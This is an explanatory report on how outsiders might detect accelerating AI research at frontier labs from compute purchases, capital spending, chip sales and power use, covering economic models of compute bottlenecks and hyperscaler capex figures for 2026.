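# Compute purchases, capital spending and power use as external indicators of AI progress

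## What outsiders are trying to detect, and what they can see

External indicators of AI progress are signs, visible from outside an AI company, of how quickly it is developing more capable systems. Some are test scores or product launches. Others are physical and financial, such as orders for AI chips, data-center construction, electricity contracts, and capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Analysts watch the physical and financial signs because AI companies keep most of their research private but cannot run machines on this scale without buying or renting them, housing them and powering them.

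Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. Outsiders would most like to know whether research inside one of these labs has sped up sharply, and especially whether it has done so because AI systems now do part of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) considers it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, and gives AI that speeds up AI research as its example of how a dramatic acceleration could happen. METR, an independent evaluator, measured an acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 with access to the company's internal data. Most outsiders lack such access and have to rely on what they can observe of chips, buildings and power lines.

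### What a frontier lab does with compute

Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation they perform. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Serving customers is a form of inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or write code.

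Final training runs can account for a small share of the compute an AI company uses for research. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data, and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it means an outsider who looks only for giant training runs could miss most of the research and development.

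Labs also run inference for themselves. An AI agent that writes and tests code uses the same kinds of chips whether a customer or one of the lab's researchers gave it the task. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Experiments, training runs and research agents together make up a lab's research compute.

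*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how a lab divides its compute among different uses. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, research automation is a better explanation than business growth. Outsiders rarely see this split, and a lab can change it without buying anything. In its filing to sell shares to the public, quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its chips and rented capacity "a single, fungible pool" and says it shifts them between paying customers, internal needs and the development of new models.

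### What it means for research to accelerate

Research acceleration is a rise in the rate at which a lab improves its models. Gan writes that rate as a formula:

pace of research = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is all the compute the lab has installed, and x is the share that goes to capability research. F is the capability of the lab's current model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with help from a model that capable. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. In Gan's baseline ε is one half, so halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its former value.

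A lab can therefore speed up its research by installing more chips (raising K), moving chips from customers to research (raising x), or getting more research out of each chip (raising φ). With ε at one half, raising the research share from 50 to 75 percent makes research about 22 percent faster with no new chips. The effect of φ could be far larger. In Gan's scenario, research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. These values are model assumptions that nobody has measured, but the model's structure is useful because only raising K requires ordering hardware. Acceleration from better algorithms on roughly the existing hardware is called software-only acceleration, and researchers disagree about how far it could go before a lab needed more chips.

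A lab can also automate more of its work without making faster progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, point out that labs may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace. An outsider who learned that agents now run most of a lab's experiments would still not know whether its models were improving any faster.

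### Why released models are a poor guide

Outsiders can measure a lab's progress most directly by testing each model it releases and plotting the scores over time. This works as long as the lab releases its best model soon after finishing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, reports that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, the companies have struggled to make the models safe enough to release, and people inside and outside them are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

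The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't measure the gap in months or by any test. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

A changing gap between a lab's internal progress and its public releases misleads outsiders much more than a constant one, which would only show them the true curve a few months late. If a lab holds back more of its work as its models become harder to control, public scores can level off while internal research speeds up. A lab that clears a backlog can release several strong models in a row without any change in its research. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, which would widen the gap. A lab can also use a model it never releases in its own research,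 which is the activity outsiders want to know about.

### From research plans to electricity

Physical indicators are attractive because they do not depend on a lab's decision to release anything. However, several steps separate the research from the physical trace.

Suppose a lab's leaders decide to run many more experiments, or to put thousands of agents to work on research. This plan becomes demand for compute when someone works out how many chips it will take and by when, and the lab adds that figure to its forecast of what customers will need. The forecast therefore combines research and customer demand before anything is visible outside the company.

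Purchase commitments are contracts that bind a company to buy or rent capacity in future years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion in Anthropic's October filing, including $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. A week later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amended filing put the total at $895.4 billion. Both figures show that Anthropic expects to need a great deal of compute, but not what the compute is for.

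The lab that uses AI chips is often not the one that buys them. The buyer may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and data-center owners (chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta), and the capital spending then appears in the hyperscaler's accounts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024, so its cloud spending covered all the compute it used. To compare chips of different makes, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which expresses any stock of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Since the unit is based on peak speed, idle chips count as much as busy ones.

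Construction of a data center can begin long before its chips arrive. Epoch AI argues for tracking large data centers because they give "early, concrete signals" of how fast AI development capacity is expanding. That is a fair claim about capacity, but it doesn't establish who will use the building, and the names on the paperwork may not identify the user. For example, Forlini reports that Anthropic, under a program it calls Anthropic Direct, leases compute from partners who secure the real estate and power and manage the sites.

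Analysts can also estimate a lab's computing capacity from the power capacity of its data centers. OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The method is much less precise for a lab inside a larger company. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranged from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because it is uncertain how Google divides its compute among DeepMind, cloud customers and other AI work.

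A lab that needs compute quickly can skip most of these steps by renting existing capacity. According to Rijo, Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Such rentals are an operating cost for the lab, and they can give it more compute within the quarter without adding to the world's stock of chips, buildings and power connections.

### Three tests for an indicator

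Some indicators respond late because of lead time, the delay between deciding to obtain capacity and having it in operation. A data center that opens in 2028 reflects decisions made years earlier, so it is poor evidence about research in the month it opens. Contracts and chip orders reflect a decision sooner, but the decision may rest on a forecast. A lab that expects its research to speed up next year could sign the same contract as a lab whose research has already sped up.

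When a company acquires more compute, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is for research, because customer demand is currently a strong alternative explanation. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, when it also rented a large amount of short-term compute. Revenue growth of nearly half in three months could by itself lead a company to seek more chips.

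A lab that wanted to hide a surge in research might buy compute through partners or describe research capacity as capacity for customers. It might also reassign chips it already has instead of buying more. Labs routinely move compute between uses, so reassignment hides a surge just as well even when the lab doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### How much one observation is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports the claim that research is accelerating. It is the probability of the observation if research is accelerating, divided by its probability if research is not accelerating. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is not evidence either way, however dramatic it looks. An observer multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave to acceleration beforehand, called the prior odds, to get the updated odds.

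In an illustrative case with invented numbers, strong capex growth has a probability of 0.7 if research is accelerating and 0.6 if customer demand alone is driving the spending. Strong growth is then about 1.17 times as likely under acceleration. It would raise an observer's probability of acceleration from 20 percent (odds of 0.25) to about 23 percent (odds of about 0.29). Weak growth would lower it only to about 16 percent. Moving from 20 percent to 50 percent would take an observation four times as likely under acceleration as without it, such as one with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.175.

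Each of the three tests concerns a different part of this fraction. If an indicator moves too late, the probability of seeing it is the same in both cases and the ratio is 1. Booming customer demand raises the denominator, and concealment lowers the numerator. The size of the spending does not enter the calculation, so a record year for capex can be weaker evidence than a small anomaly that customer demand would rarely cause.

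In their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sarma and colleagues recommend combining many weak indicators. They define AGI mainly as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If AGI may be only months to a few years away, they expect forecasting to resemble quantitative finance. Statistical models would use compute spending, benchmark results, internal deployment metrics, hiring and capex plans, and the mood of technical communities, and human analysts would adjust the output. They rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, but the rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts dates.

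Combining several indicators helps up to a point. Five independent observations, each with the likelihood ratio of 1.17 from the example, would raise the observer's estimate from 20 percent to about 35. But a chip order, a building permit, a power contract and a jump in capex may all come from one decision to build one data center, in which case they count for little more than a single observation. Hiring and benchmark results add more because their causes are partly separate. The most informative items on the list, such as how many experiments AI agents run, are proprietary. Sarma and colleagues want the labs to track these in standard formats that they could later share with regulators. They judge it "far less reliable" for outsiders to infer the degree of automation from indirect signals.

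## Whether faster research would need more hardware

In Gan's formula, better AI help multiplies the pace of research however many chips the lab has, so a shortage of compute can slow research but never cancel the benefit of AI help. Many researchers doubt this. Testing an idea for a better algorithm usually requires training models, which takes chips. If a lab had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might be waiting for a machine. How much outsiders can learn about AI progress from hardware depends on how tightly compute limits research.

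### A production function for research

Economists use a production function to describe the problem, which is a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The usual version for AI research has two inputs, compute (K) and research labor (L). Research labor includes both human researchers and AI systems doing the same work.

R = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

R is the pace of research, a is the weight on compute, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). When s is below 1, the inputs are complements, and if compute is fixed, R has a ceiling that it can't exceed however much labor is added. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for missing compute. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which has no ceiling. Gan's formula corresponds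 to this case.

Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab starts with K and L both at 1, so R is also 1. AI then raises research labor to 100 while compute stays at 1. If s is 0.5 (r = −1), the pace becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If s is 2 (r = 0.5), it becomes (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity s | Pace with 100 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Rise in marginal product of compute | Gain in pace from 10% more compute |
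|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 3.9 times | 9.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | none | 10 times | 4.9% |
| 2 | 30 times | none | 5.5 times | 0.9% |

The marginal product of compute is the extra research a lab gets from a little more compute, and in this formula it equals a(R/K)^(1/s). It starts at 0.5. After the influx of AI labor, it rises to about 1.96 if s is 0.5 (3.9 times as high) or 2.75 if s is 2 (5.5 times as high). At either value of s, a lab whose research has just sped up will want more compute, unless chip prices rise just as much or further research becomes less valuable. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from a surge in the lab's chip orders whether compute was holding its research back.

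A lab loses more while it waits for new compute if s is 0.5 than if s is 2. If s is 0.5, the lab has already hit the ceiling, and its pace can rise further only about as fast as its compute does. If s is 2, it works at thirty times its old pace with the chips it has, and 10 percent more compute would add less than 1 percent. New data centers take years to plan and build, so it is unclear whether the extra compute can arrive in time to matter.

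The example leaves out that AI systems doing research also need chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many such AI researchers a lab could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. At about 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day of work, that is enough for 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's models, and it uses all of the inference compute, including what now serves customers. But frontier labs employ only thousands of human researchers, so even 1 percent of that capacity would greatly increase L without any new chip purchases.

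Experiments are harder to supply this way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute as what AI researchers run on. It notes that compute for experiments could also be a strong complement to research labor, but leaves that to future work. Most of the disagreement is about the role of compute in experiments.

### Davidson's case that compute need not block it

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought tries to answer the bottleneck objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with estimates of r from the rest of the economy, which run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With a at 0.5, these would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers a lab added or how clever they were. One estimate for US manufacturing (s = 0.7, or r of about −0.4) implies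 a cap of about 6 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had used that estimate to argue that a software-only acceleration would end early.

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI labs. In the factory studies the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two, but he needs to know what happens when it changes by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI would bring smarter and faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

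Estimates of r also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms have time to reorganize production around whichever input has become plentiful. This may take a manufacturer years or decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize a lab's work in days or weeks.

Davidson then questions whether compute is really fixed. Research needs experiments, and if better algorithms halve the compute each one takes, a lab can run twice as many on the same chips. A critic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that a lab can't run more of those on the same chips. Davidson points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow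 down. This is decent evidence about the field as a whole but weaker evidence about any single lab, since a fast-growing lab could have kept running as many large experiments as before.

He also argues that a low cap is implausible. A cap of 10 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make AI software improve more than ten times as fast as it does now. He finds this hard to believe, because they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the software. They would also need only one way to improve AI that is not limited by compute. He bases all of this on his judgment and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low cap.

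Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts s between about 0.83 and 1. He too thinks compute and labor are probably complements, though weak ones. He considers the gap between the ends of his range unimportant in the early stages, which understates the difference a little. By the formula, a thousandfold rise in labor makes research about 32 times as fast if r is 0 but only about 10 times as fast if r is −0.2. Even the lower figure would be a huge acceleration without any added hardware.

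His forecast is more cautious than his arguments might suggest. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, at some point, software improvements made within a single year will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, with no new hardware.

### The argument that software progress depends on scale

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes a dependence on compute that Davidson's points about experiments do not address. Many software improvements give their full benefit only in very large training runs. A lab could run all the experiments it wanted and still lack the compute for training runs large enough to get that benefit.

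Researchers usually measure software progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of this progress comes from using a few old ideas at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas, which more researchers could presumably speed up. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

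The extrapolated gain for training runs of 10^23 calculations exceeds 20,000 times. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On this account, part of what looks like fast research is the growing benefit of larger training runs, so a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would get none of that part.

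The evidence for this argument is limited. The largest of these experiments used 10^18 calculations, so the headline figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho also attributes much of the progress in software to better training data, which may depend less on scale, and notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another possible way around the problem. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. A fixed stock of chips would give a lab a strong incentive to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, though nobody knows how much it would find.

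Ho concludes that a software-only explosion is less likely than he used to think, but that the bottlenecks are not strong enough to rule it out. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at roughly 15 percent, which is inside Davidson's range. He also thinks automating AI research would definitely speed up progress. Ho and Davidson disagree about how much limited compute would slow progress, but neither expects it to prevent every acceleration, and outsiders would want to detect even one far smaller than 100,000-fold.

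Duplicated work, as well as compute, could limit the pace of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams can end up doing the same work, and that repeating a discovery is mostly worthless. If duplication were the main constraint, a lab would gain little from adding still more AI researchers and would have less reason to buy chips to run them.

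### Estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure s inside frontier labs, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year.

Their method relies on prices. If a lab keeps its costs down, then when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, it will use more compute per researcher. The size of the response reveals how easily it can swap one for the other:

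ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/c) + constant

Here w is the wage, c is the price of compute, and K is the compute the lab uses for research. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a commercial database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates for AI chips. They assumed that AI did no research in these years, so L is the number of employees. They estimated s at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

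They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of times a lab's research compute would cover a training run as large as its biggest. This allows for the possibility that research on larger models needs larger experiments. With this change, the same data gave an s of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an s of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

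The estimates point in opposite directions because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, so this shift implies that labs treated the two as substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. By that measure, the same spending went increasingly to an input whose relative price was rising, which implies that labs couldn't do without it.

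Whitfill and Wu find that a software-only explosion is at least possible if s is above 1. If s is below 1, an explosion could occur only if new ideas became easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have started one without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on research and development outside the final training runs as on the runs themselves. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

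The assumption is especially problematic for the second estimate because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year. The calculation also holds training compute constant, so s depends only on headcounts and prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

Labs bought more compute in these years partly because they were scaling up their models, and the method behind the first estimate can mistake that for a response to falling prices. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the finding of easy substitution does not hold in this one.

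### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive and propose that labs run experiments. A lab could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labor and experimental compute and compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor in place of human labor. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

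The survey would be easy to run but might not separate the rival views. In the worked example above, doubling the researchers alone speeds up research by 33 percent if s is 0.5 and by 46 percent if s is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. With ten times the labor, research is 1.8 times as fast if s is 0.5 and 4.3 times as fast if s is 2, a gap that an experiment could plausibly detect. A lab can't hire ten times as many people for a trial, but it can run the experiment by giving a team ten times as many AI agents.

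Only labs can run such trials on frontier-sized models. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They want governments to consider requiring labs to report relevant data, including how labs divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research.

### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts what to expect if compute is the limit. It links growth in compute to growth in the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a software task AI agents can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months, while the compute behind the models also grew at a steady rate.

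In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments. The model does not include research labor. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithmic quality is a fixed multiple of that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to it, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

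Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability the delay would be seven years.

The model assumes that compute is the bottleneck, so it can't help decide whether it is. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a software-only acceleration. It also tests one implication of the model, that time horizon rises with training compute at a similar rate in two families of AI models built with different algorithms. The fit was good, but the paper notes that this doesn't distinguish its model from others.

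More recent data are harder to reconcile with a link between time horizons and compute. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the doubling time for time horizons has shortened to about three months since 2024. If time horizons still grew in proportion to compute, the growth rate of research and training compute would have had to more than double as well. But the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling only about every seven months. This doesn't refute the model, because a lab's compute could have grown faster than the world's stock, or the lab could have moved chips from serving customers to research. Outsiders can still usefully compare capabilities with research compute, because if research is compute-limited, capabilities should not grow faster than research compute for long.

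### Three cases and the traces they would leave

The arguments and estimates are compatible with a mixed outcome, in which research speeds up severalfold on existing chips and then needs more hardware to keep accelerating. The predictions are easier to see in three simpler cases.

In a software-only acceleration, the lab's chips, buildings and power grow at their old rates, and the main change is in how the lab uses them. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

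As the worked example shows, the lab would still want more compute. Its orders might rise, but they would follow the acceleration instead of making it possible. If the lab diverted chips from customers in the meantime, outsiders might notice higher prices, tighter usage limits or more short-term rentals. The absence of unusual construction would be almost no evidence against an acceleration of this kind. METR's finding that growth in compute does not explain the speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence that it can happen in practice.

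A speed-up of this kind would not necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more compute or people if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate is that each point raises it by 9 percent. That estimate relies on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, but they also expect the percentage per point to be rising.

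If compute limits research, AI help raises the pace until it nears the ceiling set by the lab's current compute. After that, the pace depends on how quickly the lab adds more. The lab would first outbid others for existing capacity, then place larger orders, and finally pay for construction. Hardware would have to grow before any lasting gain in the pace of research, so flat compute would be good evidence that no long acceleration was under way.

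Rapid growth in spending would be much harder to interpret, because faster research and customer demand would raise spending together. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis and consider it self-evident that it already operates in individual companies.

If AI also sped up chip design and manufacture, the effects would be visible at chipmakers and their suppliers as well as at the labs. Better designs would provide more computing per chip and per watt, so the world's computing capacity would grow faster than spending or electricity use. Better manufacturing would produce more chips from each factory and eventually lead to new factories, with more data centers and power plants to run the chips. In either case, the stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, would start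 doubling in clearly less than seven months.

AI already helps design chips, and Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that robots could one day automate chip production. They expect software progress to speed up first, because a lab can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

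## Capital spending and chip orders

Capital spending is the easiest hardware indicator to find because public companies report it every quarter. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. To use that rise as evidence about research, an outsider has to work out how much compute the money bought and why the companies wanted it.

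| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
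| Total | over $210 billion | +84% | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarterly figures for Microsoft come from subtracting the other three companies' figures from the total, and the January forecast for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate. The combined forecast rose by at least about $80 billion between January and July and has barely changed since. The companies have so far described their 2027 spending without giving numbers; Google, for example, said its spending would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

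The forecasts and the quarterly results don't quite measure the same thing. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their forecasts, Google and Meta would have to spend between $112 billion and $132 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than in the third, while Amazon and Microsoft would have to cut their spending by about 25% to meet theirs. Amazon has announced no such cut. The mismatch is more likely because its forecast covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure also includes finance leases.

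### What capex includes and omits

A finance lease is a rental that gives the user so much of an asset's value that accountants treat it like a purchase. Some companies include these leases in their reported capital spending, and others list them separately. Microsoft cut its 2026 capital spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, which suggests that it counts some rented capacity as capital spending once the supplier delivers it.

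Google says about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, which generally last six years, and 35 percent went to data centers, which last seven to 40. So at most about $33 billion of its $51.4 billion in capex bought computing equipment. A new building can house several generations of chips, so heavy construction in one quarter can add a lot of capex and very little compute. Amazon's total also covers its retail business. Its cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion, about 65 percent of the total.

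Capex also excludes much AI hardware, including chips that companies rent under ordinary contracts. It excludes leases that companies have signed but that have not started, and these have become very large. Google reported $152 billion of such leases and similar obligations at the end of September. Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not started, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google also builds systems around its own AI chips, called TPUs, to sell to other companies. It buys the parts as inventory, so these systems add to the world's compute without adding to Google's capex.

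Companies can also arrange for someone else to own the hardware. Meta has a 20 percent share in data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It has committed to invest about $8 billion and will then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Its partners are to provide the other $33 billion, which won't count as Meta's capital spending when they spend it. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether Meta's own share will count.

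Chips can be financed through a similar arrangement. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were offering to lenders. A special-purpose vehicle (a company created for a single transaction) would borrow the money, buy TPUs, lease them to Anthropic and use the rent to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, would protect the senior lenders if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. The vehicle would hold the debt, reportedly to keep it off Anthropic's balance sheet. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

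If it did close, the hyperscaler total would omit chips worth about as much as Meta's entire capex for the quarter, even if no company was hiding anything. Broadcom's sales would still include those chips, which is one reason to check capex against the records of the companies that sell the hardware.

### Separating price from quantity

Spending is price times quantity. If the price of a unit of compute stays the same, an 84 percent rise in spending buys 84 percent more compute. The same rise buys about 2.5 times as much compute as before if the price falls by 25 percent, and about 1.5 times as much if the price rises by 25 percent.

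The first of these price changes looks closer to the long-run pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Compared with the growth in capex, this suggests that the price of compute has been falling by around a quarter a year. The inference is rough because the four hyperscalers are not the only buyers of AI chips, their capex includes buildings and warehouses, and the two growth rates cover different periods.

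Spending can also be converted into compute using the cost of a single data center. Epoch AI lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips and capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and its power equipment. At this rate, $210 billion would pay for 4.2 million H100-equivalents. But the rate reflects one project's chips and prices, and a site opened a year later with better chips could provide far more compute for the same money.

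Prices can also move the other way, especially when several parts of a server become scarce together. Suppose that memory makes up a quarter of the cost of a server and that its price doubles. The server then costs 25 percent more. A company that still wants the same number of servers has to raise that part of its capex by 25 percent, and it gets no additional compute for it. A company with a fixed budget gets 20 percent fewer servers, and an outsider who looked only at its spending would see no change at all. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any component.)

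Anthropic's compute bill rose 77 percent in one quarter, to $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The bill included $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, as Rijo reports. Anthropic doesn't say how much more. If the premium was 50 percent, the same compute would have cost about $3.3 billion under a long contract. Anthropic would then have paid the other $1.7 billion, equal to as much as two fifths of the quarter's increase, to get the compute quickly. An analyst who treated the whole rise as additional compute would overestimate how much compute Anthropic had added.

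A sudden rise in demand may well raise chip prices before it raises output, since factories cannot produce many more chips in a single quarter. High prices are then evidence that buyers want more compute than is available, but not evidence of how they plan to use it.

### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by counting chips instead of dollars. Only a few companies design AI chips in large numbers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the world's total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. The calculation for each type of chip is simple in principle:

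H100-equivalents = (revenue from the chip ÷ its average price) × (its peak speed ÷ the peak speed of an H100)

The first part gives the number of chips sold, and the second converts that number into a common unit. If a supplier or its manufacturers disclose shipments, an analyst can use those figures instead of dividing by price. Adding up the results for all chip types gives the quarter's new capacity.

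Estimating compute from chip revenue is hard because suppliers rarely publish revenue for each chip separately. Suppose a supplier earns $30 billion in a quarter from two chips. The older one sells for $30,000 and is as fast as an H100, while the newer one sells for $50,000 and is 2.5 times as fast. If all the revenue came from the older chip, the supplier sold a million chips, equal to a million H100s. If it all came from the newer one, the supplier sold only 600,000 chips, but they equal 1.5 million H100s. The same revenue can therefore represent 50 percent more compute, even with fewer chips sold.

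Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, some 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of them were powerful recent models, which raised the average chip from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. An outsider who counted only units would have missed about a fifth of the new capacity.

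The assumed average price is another source of error. Large customers get discounts, and suppliers may sell chips together with networking equipment or in whole racks. If the true average price is 20 percent below the assumed one, the supplier sold 25 percent more chips than estimated. Chips that a hyperscaler designs for itself may have no market price, so analysts have to work from what it pays its manufacturing partners.

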